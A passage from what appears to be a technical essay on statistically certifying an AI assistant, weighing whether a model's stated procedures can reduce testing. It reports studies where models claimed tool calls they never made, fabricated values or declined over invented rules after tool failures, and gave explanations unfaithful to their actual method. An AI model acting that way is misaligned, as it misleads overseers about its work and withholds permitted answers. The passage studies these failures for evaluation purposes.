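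The true average over the scope is the weighted sum Σ p_i s_i + u × s̄, where s̄ is the true average on the remainder and the only term the tester doesn't know. L(x, n, δ) exceeds s̄ with probability at most δ. Multiplying both by u and adding the known terms doesn't change this probability, so the left side of the first condition is a lower confidence bound for the whole scope, with the same failure probability. The other three conditions work the same way. The rest of the argument is the same as for the basic test. The printed proof refers back to Theorem 1 for this part, so it has the same gap, which can be fixed in the same way.

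The published text also has s_i where r_i belongs, both in the last condition and in the proof, so good scores count as absurd answers. A system with a flawless procedure for 60% of the scope would have at least 0.6 on the left side of the condition, far above any sensible limit, and would fail because it scored well on that part.

The other slip is in the proof, which swaps δ and δ/2 in the two conditions on ridiculous answers. The procedure correctly uses δ for the passing condition and δ/2 for the failing condition, since only the failing verdict has to split δ between two tests.

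When applying the theorem, the tester should fix the list of explanations before drawing the questions. In the online version, explanations arrive during the test, and the tester discards any earlier answers that a new explanation covers. Suppose a system's absurd answers are scattered over hundreds of small topics. The sample includes one of them, the system states a correct procedure for that topic, and the tester discards the bad answer. The sample now looks clean, even though the system's answers on the other topics are as bad as before.

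### Half multiplication, half literature

Leyton-Brown and Shoham illustrate the gain with a scope that is half multiplication and half literature. The system states its procedure for multiplication and answers 33% of the literature questions correctly. Each literature question then counts as much as four questions from the whole scope when assessing the average score, and as much as about two when assessing ridiculous answers.

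The four comes from comparing variances. Let a be the system's accuracy on literature, with right-or-wrong marking. Over the whole scope its accuracy is (1 + a)/2, so one question drawn from the mixture has variance

(1 + a)/2 × (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)(1 − a)/4.

A literature question has variance a(1 − a). But literature is only half of the scope, so an error in the literature average moves the overall average by half as much, and the variance shrinks to a quarter, a(1 − a)/4. Dividing the one by the other gives the number of mixed questions that a literature question is worth:

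(1 + a)/a = 1 + 1/a.

For an accuracy of one third on literature, this factor is exactly 4, because the literature questions and the mixed questions then have the same variance, 2/9, and only the halving of the error remains. That explains the choice of 33%, which is otherwise odd because such a system averages 0.67 and would miss the paper's example passing grade of 0.7. The factor would be 2.1 with 90% accuracy on literature and 11 with 10%. A factor of 11 is outside the range of 2 to 4 that Leyton-Brown and Shoham's general formula, from 1/u to 1/u², gives for this scope.

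Part of the gain depends on the sampling method used for comparison. A random sample from the mixture can contain too many easy multiplication problems by chance. The explanation eliminates this source of error because multiplication no longer has to be sampled, but proportional sampling eliminates it too, by fixing the share of multiplication problems. Compared with a proportional sample that uses a variance-based interval, each literature question counts as two, whatever the accuracy, because half the questions in that sample are on multiplication.

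For ridiculous answers, the factor is about two in any case. A run of n questions with no ridiculous answers limits their rate to about 3/n. If those questions all come from half of the scope, the limit for the whole scope is half as large, about 1.5/n. To meet the school's limit of 0.001 in this two-subject scope, 1,497 literature questions with no ridiculous answers would therefore be enough, instead of 2,995 from both subjects.

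### Arithmetic settled by a procedure

In the three-pool example, arithmetic is the natural subject to settle this way. The assistant averaged 0.95 there, and one that always used a correct procedure would presumably have scored 1, so its record already counts against the idea. Suppose, then, that the vendor submits a new version, and that the school accepts that it answers every arithmetic question by a correct procedure. The remainder is chemistry and law, with a share of 0.4. After n clean answers the condition on ridiculous answers is

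0.4 × (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) ≤ 0.001,

which requires n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.9975), or 1,197 questions. (The δ/2 in the printed proof would raise this to 1,474.) About 898 of them are on chemistry and 299 on law. At $10 an answer, grading costs about $12,000 instead of $30,000. If the averages in chemistry and law are still 0.85 and 0.60, the lower bound on the overall average is 0.903, well above the passing grade.

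A proportional sample of 2,995 questions would already have contained about 1,198 from chemistry and law, so the explanation does not make those questions more informative about rare absurdities. It only shortens the test by removing the arithmetic questions, and whether the school may leave those out depends entirely on what it assumed about arithmetic.

### What the calculation assumes

Theorem 2 relies on two assumptions that Leyton-Brown and Shoham name. The explanation must be *faithful*, meaning that the system actually used the procedure it states, and the system must use that procedure on every covered question. Leyton-Brown and Shoham call the second assumption the more optimistic one. The calculation shows how closely both assumptions must hold, but we need evidence to tell how closely language models meet them.

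Let f be the share of arithmetic questions on which the assistant departs from its procedure. In the worst case, every departure produces an absurd answer, which adds 0.6 × f to the rate of absurd answers over the scope and leaves less of the limit for chemistry and law. The table gives the number of clean chemistry and law answers the school would need if it somehow knew f.

| Departures per 10,000 arithmetic questions | Clean chemistry and law answers needed |
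|---|---|
| 0 | 1,197 |
| 1 | 1,274 |
| 5 | 1,711 |
| 10 | 2,995 |
| 15 | 11,982 |
| 17 | No number is enough |

At ten departures in 10,000, the explanation does not reduce the number of questions needed. An assistant that followed its procedure 99.8% of the time would depart from it 20 times in 10,000, so it would be useless for this purpose.

Mistakes about coverage have the same effect. If the procedure handles only whole numbers, and one arithmetic question in 600 contains a decimal, the uncovered questions make up 0.6/600 = 0.001 of the scope, which could use up the whole limit.

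The school could estimate f by drawing random arithmetic questions and checking whether the answers agree with the procedure. Showing that f is below 5 in 10,000 takes about 5,990 clean checks, more than three times the roughly 1,800 arithmetic questions they would replace. The school would need fewer checks if it treated them as part of one test. But even if chemistry and law were known to be free of absurd answers, the arithmetic checks would have to satisfy 0.6 × (1 − 0.05^(1/m)) ≤ 0.001, which takes m = 1,796. Adding the 1,197 questions for chemistry and law makes 2,993. The joint bound for all the pools requires two more, which brings the total back to 2,995.

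The same result would hold with other numbers. In a random sample, a departure from the procedure is a rare event like any other, and showing that a rare event occurs at a rate of at most R takes about 3/R trials in which it never occurs.

A correct explanation still saves money in one way. A computer can follow the procedure it gives to check the 1,796 arithmetic answers for almost nothing, so people need to grade only chemistry and law. This lowers the bill to about $12,000 without any assumption about how the assistant works, though a pocket calculator could check the arithmetic just as well.

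### Code that runs and proofs that are checked

When ruling out rare failures would take too many sampled questions, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Engineers of life-critical software have long faced a harder version of this problem. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing a single copy until the first expected failure would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114. The paper concludes that experiments cannot show which way of building such software is better, so the choice must rest on "either extrapolation or nonexperimental reasoning". The school tolerates a far higher failure rate, so sampling is feasible but takes many questions. In both cases, the alternative is to examine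 how the system produces its answers.

The best case is a procedure that the system's software executes, rather than one the model describes. If a fixed program recognizes an arithmetic question, computes the result and returns it as the answer, an engineer can check the claim that the assistant always uses the procedure by reading and testing ordinary code. Under the 2024 definition, it doesn't matter that a calculator does the work, because the system being tested is the assistant with its calculator.

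Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest prompting a model to write code for its answer. Recent experiments show several ways this can fall short. One is that the code may never run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs in which 13 models got a task wrong and found that they had made up their use of a tool in 0% to 42.5% of them. The surrounding software caused much of this. When a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, the software accepted the answer before running anything. One model called its tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with another interface, so a tester has to examine the whole installation, not only the model.

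Invented calculations may be rarer in the strongest models. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found ten cases, all in smaller models. But the search relied only on the wording of the responses, and the absence of telltale phrases in frontier models' responses isn't enough to rule out a rate of one in a thousand.

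A model can also run code that gives the right result and then answer something else. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometry problem where the program correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18 because of its own reasoning. Such cases made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four open models on each of four sets of maths problems. For a certificate, the remedy is to use the program's output as the answer, so that the model cannot overrule it.

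The model may fabricate a response when the program fails. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi, 2026) forced models to call a tool that always returned something unusable, on 1,024 items. In 14.1% of responses, the model stated a value that the tool had not supplied or declined to answer because of a rule or limitation it had invented. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but the rate reached 45.3% when the tool reported success and returned a corrupted or empty value. So the program has to report its failures clearly, and the software should then withhold the answer without consulting the model.

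Running the code shows only that the answer came from the code. If the model writes a new program for each question, each program may contain a new mistake, and no single procedure covers the whole pool of questions. The credit in Theorem 2 applies only to a fixed program that someone has checked once for all the questions it handles.

An engineer may be fairly sure that such a program is correct without being certain. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse systems with two components, either of which can bring about a safe outcome. One component is complicated, and testing supports only a claim about its failure rate. The other is so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that it may well be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, give the resulting bound:

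chance that the system fails ≤ failure rate of the tested component × probability that the analysed component is not perfect.

A perfect component lets no failures through. If it is imperfect, at worst it misses every failure of the other component, and the system then fails only as often as that other component does.

Suppose the assistant answers arithmetic questions itself, and a small program recomputes each result and blocks any answer that differs. If the assistant gives absurd answers to at most 1% of sums and the engineer puts the probability of a flaw in the program at 5%, absurd answers get through at a rate of at most 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. This is the third row of the table, and the school would need 1,711 clean answers in chemistry and law. About 300 clean answers can support the 1% figure. The 5%, however, is a judgement about the program rather than a frequency in a sample,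 and a certificate that relies on it should state this separately from δ.

Recomputing an answer requires a program that can find it. Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, and in those cases the system can supply a proof with each answer. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) starts with a student who knows that a model scores 90% on algebra but cannot tell from that average whether its answer to his particular question is right. In the paper's scheme, the model must prove each answer to a *verifier*, an algorithm that people have written and analysed. The verifier's *soundness error* is the highest probability that it accepts a wrong answer, and this limit holds for every question and every model, including one built to deceive it. If a model proves a share β of its answers to a verifier with soundness error e, at least β −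 e of its answers are correct.

For the ridiculousness limit, the worst-case guarantee is the valuable part. If the assistant releases only answers that the verifier has accepted, the probability that it releases a wrong answer to a covered question is at most e, or k × e if it may try k times per question. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model, so a new version needs no new test of it. The model does determine how often the assistant has to say "I don't know". Those refusals lower the average, and the school may count some of them as ridiculous.

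This method can cover more of the scope in some subjects than in others. A program can check whether a chemical equation balances by counting atoms, but no one has an algorithm that recognizes a correct answer about a tenancy contract. For most of law, the school still has to ask questions and pay lawyers to grade the answers.

### A rough check is enough for the average

The requirement on the average score is far less strict than the ridiculousness limit. If 299 random arithmetic answers all agree with the procedure, we can be 95% confident that the departure rate is below 1%. Departures at that rate can lower the average over the school's scope by at most 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, which is small compared with the passing grade of 0.8 but six times the ridiculousness limit.

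In the multiplication and literature example, such a check lets the tester ask many fewer questions. Suppose the tester wants a lower bound only 0.02 below the estimated average.

| Evidence about multiplication | Multiplication questions | Literature questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond a sample from the mixture | about 1,700 | about 1,700 | about 3,390 |
| Spot checks, all in agreement with the procedure | 500 | about 1,480 | about 1,980 |
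| Procedure accepted without any check | 0 | about 800 | about 800 |

The middle row divides δ equally between the two subjects. It saves about 40% of the questions because, with a clean record, the uncertainty about departures shrinks in proportion to 1/m, while the uncertainty about a middling average shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The finer the precision the tester wants, the larger the saving. The 500 answers would support the same bound even if the system had never explained anything, but the explanation gives the tester a reason to expect a clean record and so to plan, before the test begins, for few multiplication questions.

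*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for a vendor's own grades. The vendor grades a large sample and reports the results, and an auditor regrades a few answers at random. Let g be the gap between the claims that the audit should accept and those it should reject. The vendor has to grade on the order of 1/g² answers, but the auditor has to regrade only on the order of 1/g, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For example, if the vendor has falsified 2% of its grades, 149 random rechecks have a 95% chance of catching at least one false grade.

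The auditor still has to collect about 1/g² questions if they come from real users, even though the vendor grades most of them. For arithmetic, a public program can generate the questions instead. Couteau and colleagues suggest starting the program from an unpredictable number, such as a lottery result drawn after the vendor has frozen the model. Any number of auditors can then check the same set, each generating only the questions it wants to regrade.

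At a gap of 0.001, the rechecks again number about 3,000. The protocol for two sets of graders also works only if the gap is more than twice their average disagreement. On right-or-wrong marking, the vendor's graders and the auditor's would therefore have to differ on fewer than one answer in 2,000, a level of agreement that two lawyers would find hard to reach.

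## Whether models do what their explanations say

A system can state a sound procedure and then not follow it. The credit calculation assumes that the system always follows it. At the school's ridiculousness limit, departing from the procedure on ten of 10,000 arithmetic questions is enough to cancel the saving. Only experiments can show how far language models stray from what they say, and there were enough of them in 2025 and 2026 to give a rough answer.

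### Defining a concept and using it

A game theory exam contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions, yet a good mark persuades most people that the student understands the subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) attribute this trust to the fact that human misunderstandings are few and structured, and examiners choose questions that catch them. For example, someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can expose the mistake.

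In the formal version, an *interpretation* of a concept is a function that marks every relevant piece of text, such as a proposed definition or example, as valid or invalid. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of questions such that any interpretation in F that agrees with f* on all of them must be f*. A person who answers the whole set correctly therefore understands the concept. A language model, however, may have an interpretation outside F, which can agree with f* on every keystone question and still differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*.

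"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" measures how often models define a concept correctly but fail to use it. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't rhyme.

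After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the tasks that required them to write an example to specification, and 40% of those that required them to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. When judging whether an example fit the concept, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The published rate for this task is 55% because it is doubled so that guessing would give an error rate of 100%.

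Critics have objected to the doubling, and more seriously to the premise, because students also memorize definitions they can't apply. If someone can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and still misidentify cases of it, the definition was not a keystone, and the paper gives no way to prove that any set of questions is one. The experiment also has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues answer that some of the failures are ones no person who understood the concept would make, and they print examples. The examples are convincing, but they don't show how many of the same tasks people would get wrong.

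Mancoridis and colleagues tried longer keystone sets, adding correct judgments of examples to the definition. This only modestly improved the models' record on ten further questions. But ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would meet it only 60% of the time.

Another experiment in "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" is harder to dismiss because it doesn't compare models with people. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether the text was an example. If the two answers contradicted each other, the model was wrong at least once. The paper doubles the contradiction rates it reports. Without the doubling, models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases overall. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but only about 2%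 for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering.

The improvement did not carry over to a broader version of the test. In that version, a model answered a question from a standard benchmark, wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. The grades differed from the expected result 31% of the time overall and 33% of the time for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model that wrongly rejects a right answer has also misunderstood something. But a vague question with no clear answer could produce the same mismatch.

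The models in these experiments are old, but similar gaps still appear in some tests. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognize what a character in a story knows or believes with how well they use that to predict or judge behaviour. On the SimpleToM test, models scored 21 to 72 percentage points higher on recognition than on use. A Llama model recognized the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. On a second test, OpenToM, the gaps ran from −0.8 to 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at the harder-sounding task. The gap on one set of questions evidently does not reliably predict the gap on another.

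### Why a random sample escapes the problem

A short exam relies on the examiner's knowledge of how people go wrong, but a random sample of the full scope does not. If a system defines legal terms perfectly but misapplies them, those mistakes will appear in the sample as often as pupils ask questions that require applying the terms, and the system's score will fall accordingly. Mancoridis and colleagues concede that a model that scores 95% on an independent sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source. They object to inferring from exam questions how well the model will do everything else people want from it. Their objection gives the school a reason to include applied questions in the scope in the right proportion.

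Credit for an explanation is much harder to justify, because it makes the result for every covered question depend on a single good answer. Suppose the tester excused the assistant from the law questions because it had stated the relevant rules correctly, and it then misapplied them 40% of the time. If one in 40 of those misapplications were ridiculous, law alone would add 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.001 to the rate of ridiculous answers, which is the entire limit.

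Leyton-Brown and Shoham require an explanation to state an unambiguous procedure, which excludes many definitions. The definition of a sonnet, for example, doesn't say how to write one, though it comes close to a procedure for checking whether a poem is one. The models were wrong 28% of the time on this kind of task, checking examples against a definition.

### Models that explain and then answer

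*Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) derives its questions from the model's own explanation, whereas the keystone experiment takes them from outside it. Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, each explained 20 concepts in each of 14 subjects. The model then turned each explanation into multiple-choice questions with answers, and answered those questions without seeing the explanation. Counting three paraphrases of each question, there were 20 questions per concept.

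The models scored lower here than on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark that supplied the subjects, and the drop was largest in subjects such as biology and psychology, where their MMLU-Pro scores were high. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro interpret the drop as a gap between explaining and understanding. It could also come from flaws in the test, because the models wrote the answer keys themselves. A key may be wrong, or a question may make sense only next to the text it came from. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.361, so one accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other, which is too little for the method to replace outside questions.

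The results on paraphrases are more useful to a tester. The consistency score is 1 − (u − 1)/4, where u is the number of different options the model chose across the four wordings. The lowest possible score is 0.25, not 0 as the paper says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, 0.97, which is equivalent to giving a second answer on about one question in eight. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.85, or 0.6 extra answers per question. A system whose answer changes with the wording can't be applying one fixed procedure to every question the procedure covers.

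Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, come closest to testing what is required to give a model credit for its explanation, because they know the exact rule the model is asked to identify. In their main experiments, two simulated players play rock-paper-scissors. Some players follow a rule, such as copying the opponent's last move, and others choose at random with fixed probabilities. The prompt describes every candidate strategy. The model reads a record of the game, names each player's strategy and continues the game.

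One early mistake can spoil a long continuation, so the researchers also gave the model the true history at every step and asked only for the next move. The table gives the share of wrong moves, first for cases where the model had correctly identified the player and then for all cases.

| Model | Wrong moves, player correctly identified | Wrong moves, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 2.8% | 6.7% |
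| GPT-5 | 10.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30.0% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 33.3% | 47.5% |

Even the best model got 2.8% of the next moves wrong after naming the right strategy from a list that spelled out each strategy's rule. That is 28 times the 0.1% error rate at which the school's saving disappears. The rules are also far simpler than long multiplication.

In a follow-up, the models continued a random string of the letters A, B and C in which the probability of each letter depended on the preceding one, two, four or eight letters. Some prompts stated the rule and its probabilities, and others left the model to infer them from the text so far. Stating the rule helped in some settings but didn't reliably fix the failures. When the probabilities depended on eight letters, most models used the context much less, while a small program that only counted what had followed each sequence still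 did well. Drawing letters at random in stated proportions is an odd task for a language model, so these results are weaker evidence about sums than the rock-paper-scissors results. But they show that a model can be given a rule and still fail to follow it.

### What drives the answer

A model can also consistently follow one procedure while describing another. For example, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

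The explanation describes a correct way to add, and it predicts the right answer on this sum. But the model's method, which combines an estimate with the last digit, can give a different answer on other sums. If the estimate is within 5 of the true sum, the last digit is enough to identify the right answer. If the estimate is 6 too high, the nearest number with the right last digit is 10 too high. A tester who believed the model used the schoolbook method would have no reason to look for errors of exactly 10, or to expect them on the sums that are hardest to estimate.

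Looking inside a model takes access and effort. In *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, Li, Xu and Li (2025) instead change the input to test whether nine models rely on the information they say they rely on. The models predicted outcomes such as income, credit default or diabetes from rows of data in 15 datasets. The researchers removed one column at a time and ranked the columns by how much accuracy fell. They then asked each model to rank the columns by importance and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

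On census data about income, the correlation was 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.02 for GPT-4.1-mini and −0.54 for Mistral-7B. Li and colleagues conclude that models often state reasons that differ from what drives their predictions. The data support this only weakly, because none of those three correlations differs significantly from zero. In a table of 18 pairs of model and dataset, only four correlations are significant, and all four are positive, including 0.95 for a small DeepSeek model on diabetes data.

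The question is also a problem, because the sample prompt asks the model to rank the features by their importance "for predicting the target variable", which is a question about diabetes or income and not about the model. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking for diabetes closely matched the statistical associations in the data (0.91) but was unrelated to its own use of the columns (−0.10), so it may have given a good answer to the question it was asked. The ranking of the columns by the model's own use is imperfect too. A column can change many predictions without changing the overall accuracy, and when two columns carry similar information, removing either one may have little effect.

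A more direct test is to add a cue to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", then check whether it changes the model's answer and whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. Several studies up to 2025 found reasoning that left the cue out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this test works only when the cue sways the model, which happens less and less often. Success on planted cues also may not generalize. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts present a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted cues, but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

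### Well written, correct and faithful

An explanation can be well written and correct without being faithful, and a grader can easily confuse these three properties. In the addition example, the model's account of carrying the 1 was well written, and it was correct because the method gives the right sum, but it was not faithful because the model had used another method. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, similarly treats plausibility, usefulness to people and faithfulness as separate dimensions of quality, and warns that a readable and persuasive explanation may not match the model's decision process.

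An explanation can also faithfully describe an incorrect method. A pupil who says she never carries digits, and never does, has described her method accurately, so her teacher can predict every wrong answer she will give. The credit calculation allows for this, because a procedure's score on the questions it covers may be low or even zero.

| Property | How to check it | What it can bear in a certificate |
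|---|---|---|
| Well written | Ask readers | Nothing |
| Correct | Run the procedure, prove it or have an expert review it | An answer key for the covered questions |
| Faithful | Compare the system's answers to fresh questions with those the explanation implies | Credit for covered questions, as far as the measured departure rate allows |

Good writing is the property of an explanation most likely to mislead, because a grader sees it first. It is safer for the school's lawyers to mark answers without their explanations, since a fluent explanation may lead them to give a wrong answer a higher mark, and the tester would then have to account for grading error as well.

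Evaluators can use a correct procedure as an answer key no matter who states it, but a system that states one still has to answer the questions itself. Evaluators could skip the remaining questions only if the system's explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the method the system actually uses, and the system uses that method consistently.

### Predicting what a model will do next

If explanations told us nothing about a model's behaviour, they would be no help in predicting it. They do help. Mayne and colleagues measured this by giving a predictor, which was another language model, a question, the answer that the tested model had given and a second, similar question. The predictor guessed the tested model's answer to the second question, once without and once with the explanation of the first answer. The measure is the *normalized simulatability gain*:

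gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, errors fall from 30% to 20%, so the gain is a third. A gain of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it caused more errors than it removed.

The tests covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age, and came from real data except in the moral dilemmas. Explanations made every model's answers easier to predict. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, which corresponds to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The conclusion was the same with different predictors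 and when the predictor was given the model's reasoning trace instead of the explanation written for users.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth report that explanations helped both human participants and language-model judges predict a model's answers, partly by reducing a tendency to assume that the model would repeat its first answer, especially when that answer had been wrong. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the questions and on who made the predictions. The human participants also became more confident, which is desirable only when the explanation is good.

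Models sometimes act against their own explanations. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five of their predictors wrongly predicted the model's second answer after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that when the numbers were equal, its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

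Some of the unpredictability arises because a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so no explanation that describes a fixed procedure can match every answer. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, while the explanations achieved 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Variation between runs therefore doesn't account for most of the shortfall.

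It is less clear whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation produced a larger gain in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The gain is a share of an error rate of around 30%, so the difference is roughly one percentage point of predictive accuracy. Most of the information in an explanation is therefore about the problem, and another capable model could have supplied it.

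*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects a model's responses to tens of thousands of prompts, most from real conversations, flags unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause. Gemma 3, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers' agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

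These experiments supply questions of the form "would this edit change the behaviour?" with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to answer such questions about themselves, and both improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt they had not trained on. But the researchers found no evidence of special self-knowledge. The trained models only matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversation from outside, and a small model trained on data about a second model predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model did.

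Training models to write open-ended explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Three tools for reading the models' internal activations gave a predictor no advantage over reading the transcript, although each had succeeded on models with deliberately implanted quirks.

Mayne and colleagues found self-knowledge and Karvonen and colleagues did not, which may be because their studies differ in method and material. Mayne and colleagues used routine yes-or-no decisions about similar cases, where an explanation is likely to name the feature that matters. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was surprising. Their study is therefore more relevant to the school's ridiculousness limit, which depends on rare, surprising questions, than to its passing grade, which depends mostly on routine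 ones.

No rate in either study is close to what that limit requires. After reading the explanation, a predictor still gets about one answer in five wrong, which is far from a guarantee at one in a thousand. Mayne and colleagues say their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. For now, a language model's account of its own method can suggest where to look for errors and how many questions to plan for, and random spot checks can then support limited credit towards the average. The account can't replace questions about rare absurdities unless ordinary software executes the procedure it describes and returns the result.

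### Measuring the link for one system and one pool

A tester who wants to know what explanations are worth for a particular system can adapt the method of Mayne and colleagues:

1. Draw a random question from the pool, and record the system's answer and explanation.
2. Draw a second question at random from all those the explanation covers.
3. Put the second question to the system in a new conversation, without showing it the explanation.
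4. Have one predictor forecast the answer without the explanation, and a separate one forecast it with the explanation.
5. Compare both forecasts with the system's answer.

The second step differs from the published design, which chooses second questions that are close to the first. That works for comparing models, but here the model gets credit for every question its explanation covers, so the second question has to be drawn from all of them. Asking only one second question per explanation keeps the pairs independent.

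Suppose the tester collects 500 pairs in chemistry. Without explanations, the forecasts are right 70% of the time. The explanation turns a wrong forecast into a right one in 12% of pairs and a right one into a wrong one in 2%. Accuracy rises by 10 points, and the standard error of that rise is

√((0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10²) / 500) = 0.016.

An approximate 95% interval for the rise runs from 7 to 13 points. The explanations clearly carry information, and the gain is a third.

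The credit calculation depends on how often the system departs from the forecast, which this gain does not measure. If forecasts improve from 98% to 99% accuracy, the gain is a half, better than any model in the 2026 study achieved. Yet the system would still depart from the forecast in 100 of 10,000 answers, ten times too many for the arithmetic pool. For a certificate, the tester should count the departures and compute an exact upper bound on their rate. With no departures in 500 pairs, that bound is 0.6%, which is low enough for some credit towards the average but not towards the ridiculousness limit.

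*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that a language model used as the predictor can bypass the explanation. If the assistant gets 95% of its sums right, a predictor that ignores the explanation and works out the correct answers will forecast the assistant's answers correctly 95% of the time. To discourage this, Hase and Potts tell the predictor that the tested model makes mistakes and that forecasting the correct answer every time will not work. A tester can also include some explanations altered to imply a different answer. If the predictor's forecasts don't change, it is not using the explanations. For arithmetic, the best predictor is a program that executes the stated procedure, because it can only follow that procedure.

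Agreement on right answers is weak evidence of which method the system used, since every correct method of addition gives the same sums. Shared mistakes are much better evidence. If the explanation contains a flaw, such as mishandling a carry across a zero, and the system makes exactly the errors that flaw would cause, the system very probably uses that method. Within the pool, the credit calculation depends only on whether the explanation and the system give the same answers. The method matters when the questions change. For instance, when pupils move on to longer sums, a system that estimates and one that carries may no longer give the same answers.

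The tester has to repeat the measurement for each pool and each new version of the system. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the average gain was 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also cites a 2025 study in which explanations helped more on tasks that require skill than on tasks that require knowledge. Explanations that work well for predicting the assistant's arithmetic may therefore help little in predicting its answers on law.

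## Writing the certificate: a complete example and published cases

The school has to write down its test before anyone sees an answer. Changes made after that, such as new weights or a few hundred extra questions, can raise the chance of false certification above 5%.

### The plan

| Decision | The school's choice |
|---|---|
| System | One frozen version of the assistant, with its usual tools and temperature, reached through the channel that pupils use |
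| Scope | Questions drawn separately and at random from a log of what pupils asked, in the pupils' own words |
| Pool weights | Arithmetic 0.6, chemistry 0.3, law 0.1, from the same log |
| Criterion | Average score of at least 0.8; ridiculous answers to at most one question in 1,000 |
| Failure probability | 0.05 for each of the two tests for passing; 0.025 for each of the two tests for failing |
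| Sample | 1,800 arithmetic questions, 900 chemistry, 300 law |
| Bounds | Chernoff for the average, exact binomial for ridiculous answers |
| Stopping rule | No verdict until the assistant has answered all 3,000 questions; no extension and no second attempt |
| Grading | A program marks the sums and experts mark the rest, on a written scale that also fixes the score for "I don't know" |
| Explanations | No credit; graders see only the answers |

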